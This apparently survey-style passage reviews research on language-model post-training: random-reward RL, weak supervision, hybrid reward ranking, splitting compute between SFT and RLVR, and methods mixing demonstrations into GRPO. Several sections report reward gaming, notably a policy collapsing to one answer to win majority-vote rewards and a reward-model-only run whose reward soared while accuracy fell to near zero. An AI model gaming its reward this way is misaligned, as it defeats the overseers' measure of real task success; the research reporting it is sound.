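Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which is evidence that memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation. They also prove that if the rewards are independent of everything else, and no training decision depends on the verifier, then replacing the verifier with any other doesn't change the distribution of training runs. In that case, any improvement must come from something other than the verifier.

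The prompt is one source of the gains from training with random rewards. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 checkpoint was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens in place of questions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

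The starting model matters as well. The table shows average gains on synthetic arithmetic at three stages of OLMo-2's original training.

| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Early in the next stage, with more task-focused data | not compared here | +26.8 points |

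At the end of pretraining, improvement clearly depended on accurate marks. At the later checkpoint, four of eight runs with random rewards reached at least 59%, from a start of 13.5%. The effect was unstable, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from that stage. Attributing a gain to the verifier therefore requires a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably several runs with each type of reward.

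### Right answers with reasoning that doesn't support them

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen and Llama models under three conditions: very few training problems, wrong reference answers, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs. They used only problems that the starting model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model had some successes to learn from on every problem.

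Rahman and colleagues measured when the training reward saturated, defined as first coming within 1% of its highest value. Trained on eight math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and had gained 29.7 points on MATH500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Neither model improved much after saturation. They conclude that a slow rise in training reward goes with learning that carries over to new problems, while a fast rise is a sign of memorisation.

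Later saturation didn't always go with a larger gain. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated after 170 steps, sooner than the math version, but gained more on MATH500 (32.1 points). Unlike the Llama model, the Qwen models had no instruction tuning, so some of their larger gains may come from learning the answer format.

In the runs with wrong labels, the researchers replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen still improved at math and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama's results got worse at 50%. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the rewarded answers.

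Rewards that needed no reference answers were even worse. One rewarded the model for its own confidence, and performance collapsed in every setting. The other rewarded agreement with the most common answer among the rollouts, and helped only the math-specialised Qwen models. In one of the failures, the policy moved towards giving the same answer to every question, because that guarantees agreement.

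Rahman and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each correct response supported its answer. On math problems, the reasoning supported the answer much less often for Llama than for Qwen, although Llama's responses were more varied. The earlier measures of coverage count any response with the right answer as a success, so a starting model can score well on them even if it finds sound solutions to few of the problems.

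To test whether improving the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning would help, the researchers prepared different versions of Llama-3.2-3B. They further pretrained some on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each version on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Training on full traces delayed saturation and led to reasoning that supported the answers more often.

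With eight training problems, or with majority-vote rewards, only the models trained on full traces made substantial gains. Further pretraining made those gains larger but did not replace the traces. With 70% wrong labels, full traces helped only after further pretraining. Training on final solutions alone also gave a modest gain in that setting, so it provides weaker evidence that traces are necessary.

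The traces contained about 1 billion tokens and the final solutions about 0.27 billion, so the two kinds of SFT differed in quantity as well as content. But the amount of training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 52 billion tokens of further pretraining did not make up for missing traces. The experiment covers only one small model in mathematics, but in it pass-fail training failed until the model had been trained on worked reasoning, even though there were already successes to learn from.

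### Ranking the responses that get the same mark

Another way to add information is to keep the verifier's mark and rank the responses that received the same mark. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this with HERO, a method that uses scores from a learned reward model. On 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, the paper's best rule-based verifier passed 68.4% of correct responses and no wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model passed 91.7% of correct responses but also 46.4% of wrong ones.

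HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately among the passing and failing rollouts on a prompt, so that the lowest in each set becomes $s=0$ and the highest $s=1$. The reward is then

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha s & \text{if the response fails,}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, responses that fail the verifier get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and those that pass get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A failing response can therefore never outrank a passing one, whatever scores the reward model gives them. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

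If all eight rollouts fail, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but HERO still ranks them by their reward-model scores. The small range of those scores doesn't limit their influence here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, the top-ranked failure gets an advantage of about 1.5, almost as large as the 1.73 that a pass received in the earlier group with two passes. This helps if the top response is correct but in an unusual format, and does harm if it is wrong but convincing.

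The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average scores on four test sets with easily checked answers and on two judged by GPT-4o. Before reinforcement learning, a short SFT stage had brought the model to 48.2 and 47.1, respectively.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 and 54.6 | 58.3 and 57.1 | 62.0 and 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 and 53.7 | 47.4 and 54.2 | 56.8 and 56.5 |
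| Mixed | 55.1 and 54.0 | 56.1 and 58.9 | 58.8 and 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, though its lead over the reward model was small when the training problems were hard to check. Ranking the failures contributed more than ranking the passes. A reward model with 72 billion parameters gave no clear improvement over one with 7 billion.

Adding the two rewards did not work. Tao and colleagues gave the verifier 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight, and scores on the easily checked tests were between 55.9 and 58.7, about the same as with the verifier alone. When the rewards are added, a wrong response with a high enough reward-model score can get a higher total reward than a correct one.

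Relying on the reward model alone was riskier. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average score from the reward model rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

### Rubrics for tasks with no exact check

Medical advice and open-ended writing have no stored answer to match, so trainers can have a judge model score each response against a rubric, which works like the checklist in Dash and colleagues' experiment. For medical advice, one criterion might be whether the response mentions a dangerous drug interaction.

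The judge can misapply a criterion, and like other judge models it tends to be too generous. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones. During training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a stronger judge showed no such trend.

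However, a stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Training with the strong judge improved the policy on the listed criteria but made it worse overall. Other judges, who compared responses without the rubric, preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

Full reference answers can help here even if the policy never imitates them. In another study, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they did not.

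## How should a budget be split between demonstrations first and pass-fail training after?

Most developers train on demonstrations first and pass-fail rewards later, though some mix the two in a single stage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the first approach for an open model with 550 billion parameters. The SFT stage used up to about 70 billion tokens, many of them from worked solutions and tool-use sessions that other language models had written. A single RLVR stage followed, covering mathematics, coding, search, safety and many other tasks, with 16 rollouts on each of 512 prompts per step. NVIDIA then distilled more than ten specialist models into the resulting model.

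| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |

RLVR added 27 points on the customer-service tasks and nothing on olympiad mathematics, where the SFT model already did well. We can't tell from these scores whether NVIDIA split its budget well, because more SFT might also have raised them.

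Developers disagree about how much SFT should come before reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) contrasts several published views. The DeepSeek-R1 report calls an initial SFT stage necessary, the Llama 4 report warns that too much SFT can constrain reinforcement learning, and another paper argues that reinforcement learning works better without SFT.

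### A model simple enough to solve

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) works out the best split for a very simple learner. Pretraining finds useful features in unlabelled data, and more data gives better features. A linear classifier, called the student, then uses these features to make $T$ yes-or-no decisions per problem, each correct with probability $P$.

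In SFT, the student sees a label for every decision and adjusts its weights wherever it disagrees. Each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. In reinforcement learning, the student updates its weights $\mathbf w$ only if it gets the whole problem right:

$$\mathbf w \leftarrow \mathbf w+\frac{\eta R}{T\sqrt D}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\,\tilde{\mathbf x}_t.$$

$y_t$ is the student's decision, $+1$ or $-1$, $\tilde{\mathbf x}_t$ contains the features it received, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ is the number of input dimensions. The reward $R$ is 1 if all $T$ decisions are right and 0 otherwise. The decisions are independent, so the chance of a useful update is $P^T$.

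| Accuracy per decision | Chance of an update, six decisions | Chance of an update, twelve decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |

On problems with six decisions, a student that guesses learns from one attempt in 64, while a student that gets each decision right 90% of the time learns from more than half. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with a long plateau and then speeds up. SFT shortens the plateau because the student can learn from every labelled decision from the start.

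With a fixed learning rate, rewarding any attempt that gets at least five of six decisions right, instead of only perfect attempts, makes early learning five times as fast. Later learning is slower, though, because attempts with a mistake still earn rewards.

### What moves the best split

Patel and colleagues searched numerically for the compute split that gives the highest final accuracy. With perfect labels, the fine-tuning budget is best spent on SFT, and the best share for reinforcement learning grows as the labels get noisier. In one version of their model, the student's error after long SFT approaches $\arccos(1-2\varepsilon)/\pi$ as pretraining improves, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. At that limit, a student trained with 20% wrong labels gets about 30% of its decisions wrong and solves only about 12% of six-decision problems. Sagtani and Garg's experiment was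 near the noiseless case, and GRPO added almost nothing after SFT on perfect answers.

Better pretraining also favours reinforcement learning, presumably because a student with good features earns rewards sooner. A larger fine-tuning budget instead shifts the best split towards SFT. This may be because, in this model, a longer SFT stage not only helps the student get past the plateau but also raises the accuracy that reinforcement learning eventually reaches.

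When the search over budget splits included pretraining, pretraining got the largest share. The share for reinforcement learning rose and then fell as the total budget grew. With 30% of labels wrong, combining supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning beat either alone at every budget tested. SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone at small budgets but did worse at larger ones.

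The directions of these results are more useful than the percentages. In the calculation, an SFT episode and a reinforcement learning episode take the same compute, but with a real language model the reinforcement learning episode takes more because rollouts have to be generated token by token. Labels are also assumed to be free and the verifier perfect. The best split would shift toward reinforcement learning if demonstrations were expensive, and toward SFT if the verifier were unreliable.

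Patel and colleagues looked for the plateau in a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, using GSM8K. They ran SFT on 747 worked solutions for 20 to 300 steps, with eight examples per step, then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on the other 90% of the training problems, with three seeds per set-up. Without SFT, the reward stayed near zero at first, while models that started from SFT checkpoints improved sooner. Before any fine-tuning, the model could often write a coherent answer in the right format and still get it wrong, so SFT probably taught more than the format. A GRPO run took eight hours on one GPU, and SFT took less than an hour. The experiment supports the explanation of the plateau but doesn't test the predictions about the best split.

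### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

The student in this model always gives the same answer to the same input, so the model doesn't capture how SFT can reduce the variety of a language model's responses. GRPO needs that variety to get groups with both passes and fails. Longer SFT can therefore raise accuracy and still leave GRPO fewer groups it can learn from.

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after GRPO. Repeating the same demonstrations was one reason the two scores diverged. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's SFT score kept improving for four passes over the demonstrations, but its score after GRPO stopped improving after two. Choosing the shortest demonstrations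 also raised the SFT score quickly but led to a worse model after GRPO. Some repetition helped, since two passes over half of the examples usually beat one pass over all of them.

Other studies find a similarly weak link. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three SFT checkpoints of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. Their accuracies were 59%, 47% and 43% before reinforcement learning and 68%, 68% and 66% after. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of finding security flaws in code, reports that GRPO did much worse without any SFT, but also scored 9.1% lower when it started from the fifth pass of SFT than from the third.

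A small amount of SFT can be enough to prepare a model for pass-fail training. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports 69.3% accuracy after GRPO for a model first fine-tuned on only eight corrupted examples, which showed the form of a solution without sound content. Every model trained with SFT first outperformed GRPO alone. Accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with accuracy after GRPO, although a weak correlation would be hard to detect without many training configurations.

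The choice of SFT loss can also produce a model that scores better after SFT but worse after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared many variants on logic puzzles. For one Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the variant that scored best after SFT scored worst after identical reinforcement learning.

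They attribute such reversals to the source of the demonstrations. Suppose a solution opens with a move that its author could follow up well, but that the model in training would almost always follow up differently. SFT makes the opening more likely, and in reinforcement learning the model plays it and then goes wrong. Their method, PEAR, reduces the weight on such openings. In one version, it multiplies the loss on token $t$ by

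$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is now its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. With $\gamma=1$, if the model in training gives the rest of the demonstration a tenth of the probability its author gave it, the token counts a tenth as much. PEAR also limits how large or small the weights can get. In one of the largest gains, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%.

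### Leaving learned demonstrations alone

Another explanation for the reversals is that SFT can improve accuracy while damaging coverage. Chen and colleagues' coverage profile measures how much of the demonstration data a model makes far too unlikely. For example, suppose SFT raises the pass rate on one problem from 15% to 90% and lowers it on another from 10% to 2%. Average accuracy rises from 12.5% to 46%, but the average chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts falls from 87% to 64%.

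Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, change SFT to protect coverage. The ordinary SFT loss keeps rewarding the model for becoming surer of demonstrations it can already reproduce, which can take probability away from other good responses. TailSFT works as follows:

1. Before training, record the starting model's loss on every demonstration.
2. For each batch, compute how far the loss on each demonstration has fallen since then.
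3. Leave out a chosen fraction of the batch, the demonstrations whose loss has fallen furthest, and take an ordinary SFT step on the rest.

Measuring progress relative to the starting model preserves information about which good responses were already more likely. Suppose the starting model gives correct response A 8% of the time and correct response B 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. Removing the failures would give 80% A and 20% B. If nine of ten demonstrations happen to show A, ordinary SFT moves the model towards 90% A and 10% B. A rule that stops training on a response once it is ten times as likely as at the start gives exactly 80% A and 20% B.

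Malladi and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind, with the best multiple, gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any fixed probability threshold. The theorem assumes that the ideal policy is the starting model with its failures removed, so it provides little evidence about cases where the starting model's preferences among correct responses are poor.

The experiments used OLMo-3 7B, with one set of math demonstrations and three sets of coding demonstrations. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test, but its effect on pass@1 was mixed. The table compares five pairs of checkpoints over the course of identical GRPO training. Each cell shows the percentage for ordinary SFT, then for TailSFT.

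| Test (SFT data) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level (OpenMathInstruct-2) | 24.8, 25.2 | 66.4, 69.2 | 57.7, 60.3 |
| AIME 2022–2025 (OpenMathInstruct-2) | 3.7, 4.0 | 15.2, 18.3 | 14.4, 15.6 |
| MBPP+ coding (BigCode) | 53.0, 51.4 | 74.7, 78.8 | 69.6, 73.5 |
| MBPP+ coding (Magicoder) | 55.4, 54.6 | 75.3, 78.7 | 70.5, 73.2 |
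| MBPP+ coding (OpenCodeInstruct) | 58.3, 55.8 | 81.2, 82.4 | 74.7, 76.3 |

All three TailSFT coding checkpoints had lower pass@1 than their ordinary SFT counterparts before GRPO, but higher pass@1 afterward. The three ordinary SFT coding models ranked in the same order before and after GRPO, so pass@1 before GRPO ranked the datasets correctly even though it ranked the two SFT methods wrongly.

PEAR and TailSFT push training in nearly opposite directions. PEAR puts less weight on demonstrations whose continuations the model would be unlikely to produce, whereas TailSFT shifts training away from those on which the model has improved most. Both beat ordinary SFT in their own tests, so the reasoning behind each is probably incomplete.

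### A gap in the demonstrations

Average scores can also hide a failure on a rare kind of case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studies this with MedGemma-4B, a medical language model, and simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. The model can ask about any of 18 findings before it chooses one of five actions. Its outcome reward is graded rather than pass-fail. The model earns a score for the action, which depends on how ill the patient is, and loses 0.03 for each question.

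When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the demonstrations, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model chose it in 21% of its sampled dialogues. They then tried to repair this second model with two versions of GRPO. One added a reward for questions that narrowed down the patient's condition, and the other trained asking and deciding separately. They tested the resulting models on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk.

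| Model | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk patients | High-risk patients with a near-ideal dialogue among 12 | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with the gap | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with credit for questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with separate training | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

Before GRPO, the model could produce at least one near-ideal dialogue in 12 attempts for each high-risk patient, but its typical attempt was poor. Both versions of GRPO improved the typical attempt but made near-ideal dialogues rare. One version shifted the model towards asking too few questions, and the other towards asking too many, even of patients with nothing serious wrong. Passing the coverage test was therefore necessary but not enough. High-risk patients made up only 7% of the test set, and if the 300 training cases had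 a similar mix, only about 20 of them could have rewarded improvement on emergencies.

Reinforcement learning can also create such a gap. In a task on renewing prescriptions, SFT taught the model to ask 2.8 questions on average. Ordinary GRPO cut this to 1.3 and raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but the average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The evidence is thin because each run used one training seed and the prescription test had only seven high-risk patients. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding demonstrations of the rare cases or sampling them more often, but they did not test either remedy.

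### What to measure before switching

A practitioner can learn most of what matters for this decision from one batch of samples. Sixteen rollouts on each of 500 training prompts make 8,000 responses, slightly fewer than NVIDIA generated in a single RLVR step. The results give an estimated pass rate for each prompt, which can be used to estimate the share of GRPO groups likely to contain both a pass and a fail. The model needs more SFT or easier prompts if it fails most prompts all 16 times, and harder prompts if it passes most of them every time. NVIDIA measured rewards before its RLVR stage, and for a coding specialist it dropped every problem the model solved in all eight attempts.

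The same samples show how often a response is cut off or has no answer the verifier can parse. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning without earlier SFT made both problems worse on some search tasks, so a high rate of either is a reason to do more SFT first.

Pass@k, with $k$ at least as large as the GRPO group, is more useful than accuracy alone for choosing between SFT checkpoints. Kang and colleagues found that pass@k at large $k$ and the loss on held-out demonstrations both predicted the final result much better than the SFT score did, explaining up to 50 percentage points more of the variation. However, Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k did not always rank SFT methods correctly. A rising held-out loss is a good warning that a model has repeated the same data too often, but it can mislead when the checkpoints come from different SFT methods. TailSFT, for example,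 increases coverage but can raise the loss.

Sampling the starting model as well shows how much coverage was lost during SFT. Malladi and colleagues take the problems that the starting model solves sometimes, leaving out those it solves nearly always, and use pass@1 to estimate how much pass@16 each one lost or gained during SFT. They then divide the total loss by the total gain. In the two-problem example above, the ratio is about 7. The ratio exceeded 1 in 11 combinations, and TailSFT improved coverage in ten of them and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also improved coverage in some combinations with a lower ratio.

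Two further checks follow from the theory and the clinical results. The first is to run the verifier on the demonstrations, which gives a minimum estimate of how many are wrong because the verifier misses solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps. The more errors there are, the earlier it makes sense to switch to pass-fail training. The second is to test rare cases with serious consequences separately, on a set large enough to give a stable average reward, which matters as much as the best of several attempts.

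A short trial of reinforcement learning from each checkpoint can be a misleading final test, because early rewards don't always predict later ones. TailSFT models began GRPO with lower rewards than the models they were compared with, then overtook them. In the prescription task, GRPO with credit for questions had an average reward of 0.205 for high-risk patients at an early checkpoint, slightly above the SFT model, but that reward had fallen to 0.043 by the end of training.

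## How can demonstrations be used inside pass-fail training?

When all eight rollouts on a prompt fail, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, even if the dataset contains a worked solution to that problem. A separate SFT stage uses such solutions only before pass-fail training, but several newer methods use them throughout it. Some train on the solutions and the rollouts together, while others give the model the start of a solution and reward it for finishing correctly.

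### Adding the two losses

The simplest way to train on both is a weighted sum,

$$L = w_{\text{RL}}\,L_{\text{RL}} + w_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, derive a loss of this kind from a single objective, the pass rate minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$:

$$J_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]-\mu\,\text{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

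Its gradient is the REINFORCE gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two signals do not intrinsically conflict. That is true at the optimum if the demonstrator always passes and the model can reproduce it exactly, since copying then maximises both terms. A small model that can't reproduce a large one's solutions may have to accept a lower pass rate to reduce the penalty, so the choice of $\mu$ still matters.

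Like *DeepSeekMath*, they also write the gradients of SFT, GRPO and other methods in one form,

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla\pi_\theta.$$

The first factor is a mask that drops updates likely to destabilise training, and $\hat A$ is the advantage. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, each log-probability gradient has weight $\hat A\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. SFT sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_\theta$ and $\hat A=1$, while GRPO uses the policy that generated the rollout as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

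Their method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), chooses between the two losses separately for each prompt:

1. Sample eight rollouts and find the share that pass.
2. If the share is no higher than a threshold, take an SFT step on the prompt's demonstration.
3. Otherwise, ignore the demonstration and take a policy-gradient step on the rollouts.

For Qwen models the threshold is zero, so HPT imitates only when every rollout fails. That happens less often as the model improves, so the share of SFT falls without a schedule. More imitation did not help the smaller Qwen model. Its average score was 41.9 with a threshold of zero, 38.7 with one pass in eight, and 39.0 with two in eight.

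### An outside solution among the rollouts

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that treats a demonstration as one more rollout. Each group contains seven of the model's own responses and one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Each response's advantage is its mark minus the average mark of all eight.

If the model's seven rollouts all fail, the outside solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If six of the seven pass, the outside solution gets 0.125, the same as the model's own passes, and the one failure gets −0.875. The outside solution therefore influences training less as the model learns to solve the problem itself.

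Policy-gradient formulas assume that the model being trained wrote the response, but demonstrations come from another writer. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the update by the response's probability under the model divided by its probability under the writer. This ratio can be extremely small for a long response. If the model gives each of 1,000 tokens 90% of the probability that the writer gave it, the ratio for the whole response is about $10^{-46}$.

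LUFFY applies the correction one token at a time and sets the writer's probability to 1. This avoids computing probabilities under another model, which may split text into different tokens, but it no longer corrects for the difference between the two models. Each token's weight is then the model's own probability $p$ for it, so steps the model would rarely take have almost no effect on training. In early tests, the model reinforced the parts of the outside solutions it already found likely, and its responses quickly lost variety. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the weight to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$.

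| Model's probability for the token | Weight in SFT | Weight in LUFFY before the change | Weight in LUFFY after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The change raises the weight on very unlikely tokens almost tenfold, but SFT still gives them far more weight. That may be why HPT worked better when it used SFT, rather than LUFFY's update, on the prompts the model failed. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.9 with SFT and 38.1 with LUFFY's update.

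The next table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, as reported by Lv and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | not tested | not tested |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

HPT did best with all three models, although the Llama scores for SFT, GRPO and LUFFY come from the LUFFY paper rather than new runs. LUFFY clearly beat GRPO on the two larger models but scored below plain SFT on the smallest. On two tests outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3 after HPT, 58.8 after GRPO and 49.3 after SFT followed by GRPO. By imitating demonstrations only on failed prompts, HPT seems to have avoided much of the damage that a full SFT stage did to other abilities.

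### With only 128 demonstrations

HPT and LUFFY both use tens of thousands of long solutions. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, tested training on about 46,000 problems, of which only 128, chosen at random, had solutions and the rest had only answers. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same six benchmarks.

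GRPO without any demonstrations averaged 39.8 when trained with a higher learning rate than earlier studies had used. With the 128 demonstrations, HPT averaged 38.8 and LUFFY 37.9. This is a harsh test of HPT, which needs a solution for each prompt that the model fails. But in the earlier table, GRPO scored only 34.0 with this model, almost six points lower. Although the evaluations differ in some details, the gap suggests that part of HPT's lead in that table came from a poorly tuned GRPO baseline.

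Their own method, FEST, trains on the answer-only problems with GRPO and on the 128 demonstrations with a form of DPO. The demonstration is the preferred response, and the model's own rollout on the same problem is the rejected one. The weight on each pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\ell^- - \ell^+)\big),\qquad \ell^\pm=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^\pm\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^\pm\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y^+$ is the demonstration, $y^-$ is the rollout and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The weight starts at half its maximum and shrinks as the model comes to favour the demonstration. That matters because training goes through the same 128 solutions at every one of 600 steps. A rollout counts as rejected even when it passes, so FEST has a separate setting for how strongly to push against correct rollouts.

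A variant that replaces part of the DPO loss with GRPO averaged 42.4. With two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, it averaged 41.3 and 41.2. These averages are 1.4 to 2.6 points above GRPO alone, a modest gain given standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.7 points across repeated test samples. Imitating the 128 solutions with a shrinking weight, but without penalizing the model's own rollouts, gave 39.9, about the same as GRPO alone. All the runs trained one small model on math problems.

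### One loss for every source

MaxRL averages the log-probability gradients of the passing rollouts, which in effect applies SFT to the model's own successes. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by putting ordinary text, worked solutions and passing rollouts into one pool and applying the next-token loss to all of them. If two of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets a weight of 4 and each failure gets 0. The trainer then controls the balance by changing the proportions of the data instead of the weights on two losses.

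A prompt on which every rollout fails still produces no update. The worked solutions in the pool can help with that prompt only if what the model learns from them carries over to it, whereas HPT trains the model directly on the prompt's own solution.

Song and colleagues tested the approach on a 124-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch and then taught to solve logic puzzles. The best mixed schedule ended with higher accuracy than the best staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training. However, the staged model was ahead on the basic puzzles before reinforcement learning, and staged training gave better accuracy at intermediate compute budgets. The comparison of final accuracy is also somewhat biased towards mixing, because the researchers tried more mixed schedules than staged ones and compared the best of each.

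In a second experiment, they trained a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics with pass-fail rewards, with up to 5% of the training tokens drawn from a blend of web text, code and worked reasoning. Accuracy in mathematics barely changed, but the model forgot less. It also reached higher accuracy than the staged model when both were later trained on coding. A supervised loss with its own weight was often better on one of the three puzzle tests, but the best weight varied between set-ups. The shared loss is therefore easier to tune, but the evidence that it produces better models comes only from small models.

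Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, use one loss in a different way, which avoids importance weights and can also learn from failures. They take the logarithm of the best policy under a KL penalty, the formula behind Dymetman's analysis, as the target for the log-probability of any response,

$$\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's own responses. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's log-probability and this target. The target is the same whoever wrote the response, so right and wrong demonstrations, new rollouts and old rollouts can all go into one pool.

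Suppose the starting model passes 10% of the time and $\beta=0.23$. The targets then make every passing response about nine times as likely as before and every failing one about a ninth as likely. This prevents extreme updates, but it also limits what the model can learn from a demonstration. If the starting model would almost never write a particular solution, making that solution nine times as likely changes very little, unless the update also affects similar responses.

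On Qwen3-1.7B, the method averaged 44.6% on four mathematics benchmarks over five training runs, compared with 42.2% for SFT followed by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Keeping old rollouts in the pool accounted for 1.9 points of its score.

### Starting partway through a solution

A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes methods that use whole demonstrations from those that cut them into prefixes or hints for the model to continue. A prefix can turn a hopeless prompt into a useful one. Take a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, but once in five if it starts from the first part of a correct solution. With eight rollouts, the chance of at least one pass is

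$$1-0.999^8\approx0.8\%\quad\text{without the prefix, and}\quad 1-0.8^8\approx83\%\quad\text{with it.}$$

GRPO would learn from about one group in 125 without the prefix and from five groups in six with it.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, apply this to problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Take a human-written solution and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
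2. Let the starting model continue from each cut, and keep the shortest prefix from which it succeeds at least once. If none works, pick a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
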